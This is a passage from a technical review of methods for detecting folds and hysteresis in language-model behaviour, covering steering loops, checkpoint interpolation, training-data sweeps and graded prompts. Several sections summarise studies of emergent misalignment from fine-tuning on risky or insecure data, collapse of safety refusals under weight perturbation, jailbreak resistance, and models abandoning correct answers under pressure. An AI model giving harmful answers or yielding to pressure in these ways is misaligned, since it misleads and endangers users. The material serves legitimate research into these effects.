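Multiplying two of the quantities above cancels the unknown constants a and b. At a distance ε below the fold, 1 minus the multiplier is 2√(abε). At the same distance above it, the passage from the middle of the ghost outward takes half the full time, or (π/2)/√(abε). The product is π. Kim measured it as 3.146 ± 0.017 across seven networks. This relation is useful when the experimenter cannot compute second derivatives, because it needs only a recovery rate below the fold and a delay above it.

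Kim also found that good task performance does not determine the kind of transition. Ten networks with the same design and training task, differing only in their random initial weights, all reached perfect accuracy. In five of them, a fold removed the disfavored decision. One kept both decisions over the whole tested range, three had only one stable decision, and one lost stability through a growing oscillation (a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation). In the oscillating network, the steady state became unstable at a signal of 0.0386, but the network did not jump to the other decision until about 0.0497. An experimenter who recorded only the jump would have placed the bifurcation 29 percent too high.

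### Forecasts made in advance

Jones tested the normal form at four more folds that had not been used to develop the explanation. For each fold, a separate implementation calculated the coefficients and recorded the expected passage times before running the test trajectories. Each of the two stages had 24 passages, which started at the entrance of the channel, at its middle, or at the entrance with a sideways displacement.

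One kind of forecast repeatedly applied the normal form and counted iterates, and the other used the integral. The count was the main forecast in the first stage, and it came within one iterate of the measured time in 23 of 24 cases, missing only when it gave 61 against a measured 59. The integral came within one iterate in all 24, so Jones made it the main forecast for the second stage, where it succeeded in 18 of 24 cases.

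The integral's combined result of 42 out of 48 is impressive for a method with no fitted constants, but it combines a secondary forecast from one stage with the main forecast from the other. Neither stage met the criterion Jones had set, that every main forecast fall within one iterate. In addition, seven of the counted forecasts in the first stage were for five iterates or fewer, where an error margin of one iterate is generous.

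All six misses occurred at one fold, that of a six-step cycle, in runs that began at the entrance of the channel. These runs were 3.1 to 5.2 percent shorter than forecast. The longest took 149 iterates, against a forecast of 154.7. Runs from the middle of the same channel matched the forecasts, so the error comes from the first half. Higher-order terms missing from the normal form could explain it, but the test does not establish the cause.

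These transitions were already known to be folds from their multipliers. The forecasts tested whether one equation in one variable can replace an 896-dimensional map near them, and it mostly can. The forecasts are less accurate when the loop runs freely and enters the channel on its own. In that case, the median errors at four distances from the original fold were 4 to 8 percent, all in the same direction, and individual passages differed by up to 71 percent.

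### Tracing the unstable branch

At a fold, a stable cycle meets an unstable one. An ordinary sweep never shows the unstable cycle, because the system moves away from it, but numerical continuation can find it by solving for steady states or cycles directly. Continuation usually uses Newton's method, which improves a guess using the derivative and works whether or not the solution is stable.

The simplest continuation method increases the control parameter slightly and uses the previous solution as the next guess, as in a continued sweep. This fails at a fold because no solution exists near the guess beyond that point (Raze, Abeloos and Kerschen, 2024, *Experimental continuation in nonlinear dynamics*). Arclength continuation avoids the problem by treating the control parameter as another unknown and moving a fixed distance along the curve of solutions instead of along the parameter axis.

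In the feedback rule with K = 1.5, the English state disappears at h = 0.2075, where m = −0.577, so a method that steps h to 0.21 finds no state nearby. Following the curve past this point instead increases m while h starts to fall. At m = −0.5, h is 0.2007 and the multiplier is 1.125, so the state is unstable. This unstable branch continues through m = 0 at h = 0 to the other fold at h = −0.2075, where the stable French branch begins.

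Jones traced a similar S-shaped branch in the transformer, at T ≈ 0.70. One six-step cycle disappears at a fold at a strength of 0.072992. The unstable branch connects this fold to a second one at 0.072793, where another six-step cycle begins. Both cycles are stable between 0.072907 and 0.072992. The two folds are 0.0002 apart, or 0.02 percent of the activation norm, so a sweep in steps of 0.001 could miss the whole structure.

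A score based on the text could miss it at any step size, because the two cycles produced the same six tokens at the nearby point where Jones compared them, and only their underlying vectors differed, by up to 6.4 percent. Elsewhere, along a line of 1,400 temperature settings, 182 gave chaos, and in 65 of those the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 measured steps. Recording probabilities as well as text is therefore worthwhile.

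### Continuation in an experiment without equations

Laboratory systems often have no usable equations, and experimenters can't get derivatives from a model they can only reach through an interface. Control-based continuation uses feedback instead. A controller holds the system near a target state, and the experimenter adjusts the target until the controller no longer has to act. The system is then in one of its natural states, even if it would leave that state without the controller.

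*Experimental continuation of periodic orbits through a fold* (Sieber, Gonzalez-Buelga and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this with a pendulum on a pivot that moved up and down. When the pivot moves far enough, the pendulum can rotate steadily in two ways, one stable and one unstable. As the pivot's movement gets smaller, the two rotations merge at a fold. The researchers combined feedback with an arclength method to follow the rotation from the stable branch to the unstable one in a single run of about 20 minutes.

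Near one fold, the phase of the rotation relative to the pivot changed by 60 degrees, while the size of the pivot's movement changed by only about 1 mm, not much more than the experimental error. Tuning the pivot's movement alone, however carefully, would have been unlikely to find the states in between. In *Control-based continuation*, Barton (2015) later proposed estimating multipliers in such experiments by fitting a linear approximation around the controlled cycle.

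In the feedback rule, the controller could add a push g(r − m), where r is the target. At K = 1.5 and h = 0, the state m = 0 is unstable, with a multiplier of 1.5. Setting g = 1 lowers the multiplier to 0.5, so the system settles. With r = 0, it settles exactly at 0 and the push vanishes. With r = 0.1, it settles near 0.19 and the controller keeps pushing, which shows that 0.1 is not a steady state of the system without the push at this h.

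With ordinary text, the experimenter could adjust the steering strength to hold the share of French at a chosen level, and record the average push needed to keep it there. In the feedback rule with K = 1.5, holding m at −0.577 takes a push of 0.2075, holding it at −0.3 takes 0.14, and holding it at 0 takes none. Where the required push falls as the target rises, the system is on the unstable branch between two folds. With K = 0.8, the required push always rises with the target, however steeply m responds to the push.

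Noise would make this difficult. Raze and colleagues note that estimating derivatives from experimental data is slow and very sensitive to noise, which led engineers to develop versions of the method that need no derivatives. Sampled replies are much noisier than measurements of a pendulum, and a controller that tracks only the share of French may not stabilize whatever else is changing in the transcript.

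### What the batch layout changes

The rounding differences described earlier depend partly on how a server groups requests into batches. Jones ran each of 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice from the same starting point, changing only the batch layout. All calculations used 64-bit numbers, which are much more precise than the numbers normally used.

| After changing only the batch layout | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
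|---|---|---|
| State differed by more than 1 percent | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Text differed within the last 500 steps | 173 of 192 | 7 of 192 |

When both runs used the same matrix shapes, the results were identical to the last bit. An upward and a downward sweep should therefore use the same batch layout, or the difference between them may come from rounding alone. Both sweeps should also use high precision, because in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the states separated within one or two steps at almost every setting, including the periodic ones.

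The effect can change a model's answers. Jones tested Qwen2.5-7B with Soft Thinking, a published reasoning method that feeds back soft tokens while the context grows. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed the answers to 21 percent of 256 school math problems, compared with 2.3 percent for ordinary greedy reasoning. Answers can also change without soft tokens. Three models trained for reasoning changed 14.5 to 28.9 percent of their answers with soft tokens and 10.2 to 21.5 percent with ordinary sampling. Nearly all of those changes were on problems where the model reached its token limit in at least one run.

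### From one small model to ordinary generation

Jones scanned models with up to 72 billion parameters and found chaos mixed with periodic cycles in all three model families, including at about 21 percent of settings in one scan of Llama-3.3-70B. But the detailed work on folds, including every advance forecast, used Qwen2.5-0.5B. Jones also chose which cycles to study after looking at the scans, so they may be unusually clear examples. The work is a recent preprint by Jones alone, who directed AI agents that wrote and ran the code. The code and records are public, but another group still needs to replicate the result.

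Some of the structure may come from how the loop is built and not from what the model has learned. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) reports a reproducible phase transition, measured to three decimal places, that turned out to be a property of the feedback procedure and not of any language model. Its remedy is to change the procedure while keeping the model fixed, then change the model while keeping the procedure fixed, and see which measurements change in each case.

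In Jones's controls, random steering vectors made 7.6 to 12.5 percent of settings chaotic, compared with 6.8 percent for the philosophy vector, so the chaos has little to do with philosophy. Every tested prompt also produced chaos and periodic cycles, even one consisting of a single random vector. Changing the prompt moved the chaotic regions, which then overlapped the original ones by only 1 to 37 percent. The fold at 0.06279827 therefore applies to one model with one prompt, steering vector and temperature, and is not a general threshold for steering that model.

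Ordinary generation differs from this loop in that it keeps its earlier text and samples its tokens. Keeping more soft tokens made the loop less stable. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at about a third of the tested temperatures when it read only its last soft token, but at more than four-fifths when it read the last 8 or 16. Sampling shortened the loop's pauses near the ghost. At the smallest tested distance from the fold, these pauses averaged 120 steps with the exact average embedding, but only 7.8 steps when Jones replaced it with the average of eight sampled tokens. With one sampled token per step, they became rare. The long delay that identifies a fold in the noise-free loop could therefore be almost absent from sampled text, even if a fold were there.

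## Interpolating between checkpoints and reversing fine-tuning

An experimenter can also vary a model's weights by interpolation or reversed fine-tuning. Interpolation blends two saved checkpoints, and each blend is tested without any training. Reversed fine-tuning trains a model on one kind of data, then continues training it on the opposite kind. Behavior can change suddenly in either experiment, but only reversed fine-tuning can show hysteresis in the weights, because it carries trained weights from one setting to the next.

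### Blending two sets of weights

Call the checkpoints A and B. At each setting w, the experimenter computes the weights

(1 − w)·A + w·B

and runs the same test prompts. The blend at w = 0.4 is the same whether the previous setting was 0.3 or 0.5, so this is always a fresh-start sweep, which can locate a jump but cannot by itself show hysteresis. As with steering, the next-token probabilities of a standard transformer vary continuously with the setting, so a jump is either a steep continuous change or a product of decoding or scoring.

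A and B need the same architecture and tokenizer. One should normally descend from the other by fine-tuning, or both from a common ancestor, because a network's neurons can swap places without changing what it computes. For example, a tiny network might have two hidden neurons that each pass positive inputs and block negative ones. If one has input and output weights of +1 and the other has −1 for both, the network outputs x for any input x. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the output, but averaging the original and swapped networks sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. The model halfway between two language models from separate training runs could fail for the same reason, even if those two models behave alike.

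Scaling an adapter is a special case of interpolation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights W, trains two small matrices P and Q, and adds their product to W. The experimenter can use

W + w·s·PQ

where s is a constant set before training. The original model is at w = 0 and the fine-tuned one at w = 1. To blend two adapters, one has to blend their products and not the small matrices separately. If the second adapter has −P and −Q, it has exactly the same effect as the first, yet averaging the matrices separately gives zero.

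The sweep should continue past w = 1. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) took the change in a model's weights from safety fine-tuning and added α times that change to the earlier weights. As α rose from 0 to 1 and beyond, the model's activations for safe and unsafe requests moved further apart. With one of the weaker fine-tuning methods, going beyond 1 also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) without hurting its performance on safe requests. The comparison of methods used a small transformer trained on an artificial language, so the useful range of α may differ in a large model.

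### Locating the jump

Everything except the weights should stay fixed, including the chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's). *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) interpolated from Llama-2-7B to its chat version. With the chat version's template, the untuned model repeated the system prompt, and the paper's keyword detector counted the repeated words as refusals. Running the sweep with both templates revealed the problem.

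A reasonable first grid has eleven settings from 0 to 1, with a few more on either side. The experimenter can then add more settings around the jump, as in a steering sweep. However, storing the blends in bfloat16 rounds each weight by up to about 0.4 percent, which can be more than fine-tuning changed it, so neighboring blends may become identical. Computing and running the blends in 32-bit precision avoids this.

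Each setting also needs capability tests. If refusals, math and coding all fail at the same w, the blend has probably damaged the model, whereas a change in refusals alone is more likely to be the behavior of interest.

Interpolation can show hysteresis if the transcript carries over from one value of w to the next. The experimenter would start a conversation with A's weights, change w slightly every few replies, and then reverse the changes while keeping the transcript. They should recompute the cached keys and values at each w, because the old ones came from different weights. Any hysteresis loop would then be a property of the weights and transcript together, as in a steering ramp.

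*Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) reports a variant of this test on much simpler generative networks. The researchers froze the weights at three stages of training and swept an outside bias up, down to negative values and back to zero. Sampling at each bias setting started from the samples left by the previous one, and the number of sampling steps per setting ranged from 10 to at least 1,000. With a language model, one could run a full steering ramp at several fixed values of w and look for the point along the line where a second stable state first appears.

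### What random and fine-tuning directions show

Peng and colleagues also moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. The models kept refusing harmful requests while the weights stayed near their original values, but farther out the refusals stopped abruptly, almost in a single step. They call the region where refusals persist a "safety basin". It is not a basin of attraction, because the sweep involves no training and so nothing moves the weights toward an attractor.

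The steepness of the edge is also uncertain. Peng and colleagues used 20 steps per axis and 80 prompts, and detected refusals by keywords. If the steps covered −0.5 to +0.5 of the weights' norm, the range used for their safety metric, the steps were about 0.05 apart. A smooth change narrower than that would look like an abrupt jump.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of direction. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on general knowledge, math, coding and safety, and studied the fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B.

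| Direction from the original weights | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|
| Random | Flat at first, then a collapse; the width depends on the model and skill |
| Chosen to do the most damage | Immediate collapse |
| Toward the developer's own further fine-tuned version | Similar to a random direction |
| Toward a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | Narrower and sharper than a random direction |
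| Toward a model fine-tuned on harmful requests for 10 steps | Safety collapses quickly; other skills remain |

The last row may exaggerate how general the loss of safety is, because the harmful training data and the safety test both came from the AdvBench benchmark.

Sweeping the weights in a random direction hardly tests the change that a particular fine-tuning run makes, because in a space of 7.6 billion weights the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 0.00001 in absolute value. Chen and colleagues show with 99 percent confidence that over 90 percent of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. This doesn't rule out an immediate collapse in the worst direction.

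Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage that any fine-tuning can do, but it covers only tiny changes. If a model scores 0.9 on average under random noise of 0.003 per weight, then after fine-tuning its average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(1.28 − d/0.003)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the total distance the weights have moved. The guarantee falls to 0.5 at d = 0.0038. The noise itself moves the model's weights by a total distance of about 260.

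Peng and colleagues found that performance on capabilities peaked at the original weights and declined gradually, while Chen and colleagues found flat regions for capabilities too. The choice of test may explain the difference. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, the flat regions appeared mainly when the test marked generated answers right or wrong, while scores based on likelihood changed smoothly. The flat regions also grew with model size, and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters gave a smooth curve.

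Chen and colleagues argue that the flat regions are more than an effect of a scoring cutoff, because the model often reworded its answers in them while the final answer stayed correct. This is good evidence of robustness inside the region, but much weaker evidence of a real discontinuity at the edge, where the likelihoods still change smoothly.

### The straight line and the training path

Training need not follow the straight line from A to B, so a jump on the line may not correspond to anything that happened in training. Suppose only two weights matter, A is (0, 0), B is (1, 1), and training changes the first weight before the second. If behavior switches when the first weight passes 0.9, the blends switch at w = 0.9, but the training path switches at (0.9, 0), which projects onto the line at w = 0.45.

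To compare the two, the experimenter saves checkpoints during training and projects each one onto the line:

w_t = (θ_t − A)·(B − A) / ‖B − A‖²

Here θ_t is the checkpoint after t steps and the dot is an inner product. In the example, w_t is 0.45 at the switch. The distance from the checkpoint to its projection shows how far the checkpoint is from the line. Plotting the behavior score of each checkpoint beside that of the blend at w_t shows whether interpolation closely matches the behavior seen during training.

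With an adapter, the inner product should use the full weight changes PQ, because two checkpoints with very different P and Q can have nearly the same effect.

### Training steps are time

Researchers have reported sudden changes along the training path itself, often in studies of emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, in which P is a single column and Q a single row. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that the adapter learned the direction responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps.

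The same paper describes work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who tracked such transitions with order parameters, numbers that physicists use to distinguish a system's phases. The model's behavior changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pushes on the weights. A low gradient norm is therefore not enough to show that behavior has stopped changing, so an experimenter deciding how long to train at one setting should also track the behavior score.

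These results describe a system moving under a fixed rule. Changing a control parameter changes the rule, whereas the number of training steps only measures how long the rule has been running. Even a simple fixed rule can produce a sudden change over time. Suppose a behavior's share x grows at the rate x(1 − x), starting from one in a million. It takes 11.6 units of time to reach 10 percent and 4.4 more to reach 90 percent, although the rule never changes and has no bifurcation.

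An experimenter also cannot run training steps backwards. Loading the checkpoint from step 100 restores the same weights, so there is no return path to compare with the outward one. A learning-rate schedule complicates this because the training rule changes with the step number. The learning rate would then be the control parameter, and testing for hysteresis would mean raising and lowering it.

### Alternating between good and bad advice

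Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, alternating the training data in the order bad–good–bad or good–bad–good. The data contained 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. One setup used a single rank-1 adapter, and the other used rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

The test for emergent misalignment used eight harmless questions, with 50 answers sampled for each. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded nonsense. With 400 answers, a share of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, provided the answers are independent. Sampling more answers to the same eight questions would not show whether the result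 extends to other questions.

The first results looked like hysteresis because the same data produced different behavior depending on earlier training. Training on risky advice made the model misaligned, and about 40 safe examples, less than 1 percent of a training phase, removed most of the effect. When training on risky advice resumed, the model stayed aligned.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again. They also report that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and that medical advice showed similar trends. The original switch had changed both the quality of the advice and the length of the answers. The study doesn't establish how length produced the resistance, and shortening the answers may also have changed their content or style. But the result removes most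 of the evidence that the model kept a lasting memory of good training.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports quick realignment, in which a small number of correct completions suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, even when the completions came from a different domain. The length confound in one dataset is a good reason to compare answer lengths in that experiment too, though it does not refute the result.

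A model that can be switched back and forth may still show hysteresis. Rao and colleagues used only the two extreme settings, all risky and all safe. In the feedback rule with K = 1.5, a system switched between h = −0.3 and h = +0.3 looks reversible, although it has two stable states over much of the range in between. A training experiment would need to include intermediate mixtures to find such a region.

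Rao and colleagues also looked for the transition that Turner and colleagues had reported. They measured how sharply the adapter's path turned by comparing its weights five steps before and after each point. In the first phase, the path turned sharply at about step 200, but they found no matching change in misalignment. However, the turn comes from the rank-1 setup and the behavior curve from the rank-32 setup, which weakens this evidence. The path turned many times in later phases, which is another reason not to treat a straight line between checkpoints as the training path.

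### Sweeping regularization during training

L2 regularization penalizes large weights, and its strength β is a true control parameter for training because it changes the rule for updating the weights. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, trained small networks at increasing values of β. In one version, each network started from the weights trained at the previous β. In the other, each started from new random weights.

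The continued networks kept an accurate solution up to a higher β than the fresh ones. Near the transition, some fresh networks reached the accurate solution and others reached a useless one. This is good evidence that both solutions existed at the same β, and that a jump in a fresh-start training sweep can be a basin crossing.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, derived the fold for a three-layer linear network, which simply multiplies its input by three matrices. Let η be the strength of one feature in the data and λ the strength with which the network has learned it. One steady state is λ = 0, where the network ignores the feature. The others satisfy

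β = (η − λ) λ^(1/3)

For η = 0.8, the right-hand side has a maximum of 0.351 at λ = 0.2. Below β = 0.351 there are two solutions, and the one with the larger λ is stable. The two solutions meet and vanish in a fold at β = 0.351, and above this value training drives λ to zero. For a feature with η = 0.9, the fold is at β = 0.411. In the trained networks, the error jumped at β values of about 0.36 and 0.42, close to these predictions.

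Lowering β does not retrace the path. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) notes that in such deep linear networks, the state with λ = 0 is always a minimum of the training loss. The network therefore has no second fold at which it must relearn the feature, so without noise the loop would not close at any positive β. In practice, the random choice of training examples at each step can eventually push the network out of this minimum. The 2026 study's appendices are inconsistent about whether β rose or fell during the main sweep. The positions of the jumps suggest that it rose, since in a downward sweep the jumps should come much later, if at all.

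Ersoy and Wiesner also trapped networks deliberately. At a fixed β, a network with random starting weights learned two features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data), while one that started in a state with only one feature took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other. The jump came suddenly after a long wait, even though β was constant. Across five learning rates, the average wait τ followed

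ln τ = c + E·B/r

where B is the batch size, r the learning rate, and c and E are constants. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the second term, so the wait can become very much longer. An experimenter who changes the learning rate or batch size between the two halves of a sweep could create or remove a loop that way.

The fitted relation is fairly convincing, but it is unclear which value of β produced the waits. The text gives β = 0.32, while the caption of the figure showing the trapped networks gives 0.03. By the paper's equations, the states with and without the weaker feature have equal loss at β = (η/2)^(4/3) = 0.295. At 0.32, the trapped network would be moving to a state with higher loss, which does not fit the explanation that it was escaping to a better one.

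In other networks, the history of regularization makes no visible difference. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) describes networks that reconstruct flames from laser measurements. The researchers trained ten networks with a regularization strength of 10⁻¹⁰ and ten with 10⁻⁶, then switched both groups to 10⁻⁸ halfway through training. Both groups quickly joined the course followed by networks trained at 10⁻⁸ throughout. Approaching one setting from both sides takes little compute, so it is a useful first test before a full sweep.

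### Sweeping the share of one kind of data

A proper version of the good-and-bad-advice experiment would use the share of risky answers as its control parameter. The experimenter might train with 0 percent risky answers until the behavior score is steady, continue from those weights at 10 percent, and so on up to 100 percent and back down. Each question would appear with either its risky or its safe answer, so only the proportion changes.

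Pairing the answers is necessary but doesn't rule out every confound. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives a good template for the pairing. Its 24 datasets cover three domains and four tasks, with an aligned and a misaligned version of each. The two versions share the same questions and train-test split, and the settings for fine-tuning toward misalignment and back are identical. Rao and colleagues also paired their data by question, but it still had the length confound, so length, format and tone all need checking before the sweep.

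Training at each share has to continue until the score stops changing. As with text loops, the best check is to start from both an aligned and a misaligned checkpoint and see whether their scores meet. If the scores level off at different values, longer runs at a few shares near the gap would help distinguish bistability from very slow training.

Several parts of the training procedure could create a false loop:

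- **Optimizer state.** In Adam, a widely used optimizer, the longer of the two running averages typically retains 37 percent of a contribution after 1,000 steps, so data from the previous share can affect training at the next. The experimenter can reset the averages at every share or never reset them, but should do the same in both directions. Comparing the two versions shows whether the averages matter.
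- **Learning rate.** Suppose a weight moves a fraction r of the way to its target at each step. With r = 0.01, 37 percent of the gap remains after 100 steps. With r = 0.001, 90 percent remains. A schedule that lowers the rate throughout the sweep would therefore make the downward half lag far more than the upward half. A constant rate after a short warm-up avoids this.
- **Total training.** A sweep with eleven shares on the way up and ten more on the way back would go through the 6,000 questions 21 times if it used each question once per share. By then the model may have memorized many answers. A copy trained at a constant share for the same number of steps shows how much the score drifts anyway, and a second sweep that starts at 100 percent separates the effect of direction from that of training time.

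*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data with different shares of incorrect examples. Performance and safety had already dropped sharply at 10 percent, and misalignment rose quickly as the share increased. This suggests placing many of the sweep's settings between 0 and 25 percent. However, the study varied the share in only one direction, so its results cannot show whether the model would recover at the same share at which it degraded.

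*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed bad advice with unrelated chat data. Mixing reduced misalignment only slightly, and the type of bad advice had a far larger effect. Adding unrelated data dilutes the bad advice, while replacing bad answers with good ones also trains the opposite behavior. The two methods therefore vary different control parameters, whose thresholds could be far apart.

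### A router with two folds

Kiselev's router model from the first section shows what a data sweep could look like with a fold in each direction. Its outside bias h can represent an imbalance in the data, and the experts' scores carry over from one setting to the next. With reinforcement a, decay rate γ and softmax temperature T, the folds are at h = ±H, where

H = 2γT (sinh q cosh q − q), with cosh² q = a/(2γT)

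For a = 4 and γ = T = 1, this gives H = 1.07. As h rises, the favored expert keeps most of the load until h = 1.07, and as h falls again, the other expert keeps it until h = −1.07. This system has a fold at each end, unlike the regularized linear network, so the loop closes even without noise.

Kiselev tested this with a simulated router that assigned whole batches of tokens at random according to the softmax probabilities. The load at a given h depended on the sweep direction, and the loop widened as a increased, as the formula predicts. The simulation used the same update rule as the theory, so the result mainly shows that the predicted fold persists under random sampling. It does not test whether a trained language model follows that rule.

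The theory also predicts how much load balancing will close the loop, because a balancing term of strength ρ changes a to a − ρ. Starting from a = 4, ρ = 1 reduces the loop's width from 2.13 to 0.83, and ρ = 2 closes it. In the simulation, the measured width shrank as ρ increased and became small near the predicted value. A data-share sweep could likewise repeat the full loop at several values of a second setting that is expected to weaken reinforcement. A loop that narrows steadily and then vanishes would be better evidence for a pair of folds than any single loop.

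In a symmetric router with N experts, the balanced state becomes unstable at a = NγT, so destabilizing it takes four times as much reinforcement with eight experts as with two. The router's behavior beyond this threshold is harder to predict because many experts can compete at once.

In Kiselev's small trained networks, routers that send each input to a single expert produced "dead-router" regions, where balance was much harder to restore. An expert that receives no inputs gets no training on the task, so it may stay unused even after the bias returns to zero. Kiselev notes that such regions can be practically irreversible without being an ordinary fold.

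## Changing a prompt gradually and then back

An experimenter can also leave the weights and activations alone and vary only the prompt. This is a fresh-start sweep if each prompt begins a new conversation, and a continued sweep if all the prompts go into the same conversation. The first difficulty is that wording, unlike steering strength, has no natural scale.

### Building a graded series

An experimenter can vary the ratio of examples in a prompt, for instance by including ten worked examples, with k in one style and 10 − k in the other. Using k as the scale assumes every example has the same effect, but in the log-odds formula described earlier, each further example of a style has less effect than the one before. If the support for a style grew with the square root of its number of examples, replacing the first example would shift the balance 2.6 times as much as replacing the fifth.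 The position of an example may matter too, so the experimenter should shuffle the examples in every prompt.

Another option is to vary the strength of an instruction, for instance from "slightly casual" to "very casual". This assumes only that the model responds to the instructions in the expected order, but even that assumption can be wrong. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models a question and then repeated one follow-up for nine turns. They used three follow-ups, each meant to apply more pressure than the last. The table shows the largest drop in accuracy on math word problems, in percentage points.

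| Follow-up | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 5.7 | 10.6 |
| "Are you sure?" | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| "You are wrong" | 12.4 | 11.9 |

The follow-up in the middle of the intended order had the smallest effect in both models.

The experimenter can also mix the embeddings of two prompts, using (1 − w)·A + w·B at each token position. This allows steps of any size, but the prompts need the same number of tokens, and w works as a scale only if a half-and-half mixture has an intermediate meaning. It may not, since in Backour's color blends the model almost always answered with the color of the largest component. A sweep in w could therefore stay flat for a long way and then jump only because of how the network processes mixtures.

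Edits to ordinary text that count as equal steps can also change its meaning by unequal amounts. Changing "Dear Ms. Ortiz" to "hey Maria" probably makes a request much more casual than changing "cannot" to "can't" does. Unequal steps distort the shape of the curve and the apparent width of a loop, but they do not create a loop, because a test for hysteresis compares replies to the same prompt on the way out and on the way back.

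People or a separate model can check the order of the prompts by comparing pairs without seeing any replies. The experimenter can then run the prompts in random order in fresh conversations. The prompts at the two ends of the series should nearly always produce opposite behaviors. *Positive and negative hysteresis effects*, a study of ambiguous images, used random-order pilot runs to choose the range of its series.

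An experiment on spoken sentences is a useful model for the whole procedure. Raczaszek, Tuller and colleagues (1999), in *Categorization of Ambiguous Sentences as a Function of a Changing Prosodic Parameter*, used the sentence "Pat or Kate and Bob will come", in which Kate can be grouped with either Pat or Bob. They changed the relative length of "Pat or" and "Kate and" in 12 equal logarithmic steps, each changing the ratio by about 7.5 percent. When the steps were played in random order, only five of nine listeners moved clearly from one meaning to the other, and the researchers analyzed the ordered runs of those five. Of their 20 runs, 13 showed hysteresis, in six the listener switched back early, and in one the two switches came at the same point.

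Raczaszek and colleagues also built one series from each of two original recordings, because other cues, such as intonation, may still favor the speaker's intended meaning. An experimenter can do the same with prompts by editing a formal prompt toward casual wording and a casual prompt toward formal wording. If the two series have different thresholds, the unedited words also affect the threshold.

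### From formal to casual and back

Suppose an experimenter wants to know when a model starts to answer casually. Each prompt asks for a two-sentence message to a colleague. Ten features of the prompt's wording, such as the greeting and the use of contractions, can be formal or casual. The prompt's level is the number of features that are casual, and there is one prompt for each level from 0 to 10, which gives 11 prompts.

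Each prompt in a conversation should ask for a different message, because the model could otherwise copy its previous reply. The experimenter can rotate the requests so that each appears equally often at every level. A judge who sees only the reply rates it as formal or casual. The difference in log-probability between a formal and a casual opening also gives a continuous score.

The experimenter runs the prompts in fresh conversations, in conversations that go up from level 0 to 10, and in conversations that go down from 10 to 0. To see what comparing these runs measures, suppose the log-odds of a casual reply at level k are k − 5 in a fresh conversation. In the other two kinds, a casual previous reply adds 1.5 to the log-odds and a formal one subtracts 1.5. This made-up rule gives the following shares of casual replies.

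| Level | Fresh | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 3% | 20% |
| 4 | 27% | 9% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 24% | 76% |
| 6 | 73% | 51% | 91% |
| 7 | 88% | 80% | 97% |

The upward conversations switch near level 6 and the downward ones near level 4, although the threshold without history is 5. To find out what causes this loop, the experimenter also needs to test shorter and longer conversations.

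| Comparison | What it measures | Casual replies in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversations at every level | Threshold | 50% at level 5 |
| Level 5 after a single prompt at level 4 or level 6 | Recency | 35% and 65% |
| Level 5 in the upward and downward conversations | All effects of history | 24% and 76% |
| Level 5 after five more prompts at level 5 | Persistence | 47% and 53% |

Recency is the influence of the latest exchange, and persistence is the gap that remains while the level stays the same. In this example, history has a large effect but persistence is weak. Each extra turn at level 5 shrinks the gap to 64 percent of its previous size, so it falls from 52 percentage points to 5 after five turns and to less than 1 after ten.

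Replies within a conversation are not independent, so the sample size is the number of conversations. With 100 conversations in each direction, the margin of error for the gap between the two directions is up to about 14 percentage points.

### Order, filler and earlier replies

At level 5, the upward and downward conversations both have five earlier exchanges. At level 8, the upward conversation has eight and the downward one has two, so a difference between them could come from length alone. Several controls help separate the effects of length and content.

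**Random order** keeps the level from rising or falling steadily with the turn number. It also lets the experimenter compare replies at the same level according to whether the previous reply was formal or casual. Raczaszek and colleagues made this kind of comparison with listeners and found that they were usually more likely to hear a meaning if they had heard it in the previous sentence. But random order also breaks up long runs of similar prompts, so it can hide persistence that builds up over several turns.

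**Neutral filler** replaces the earlier exchanges with unrelated text of the same length, written in neither register. If the level 8 reply after filler matches the level 8 reply in the upward conversation, the register of the earlier exchanges had little effect. If the reply after filler differs from a fresh reply, length or position in the conversation matters.

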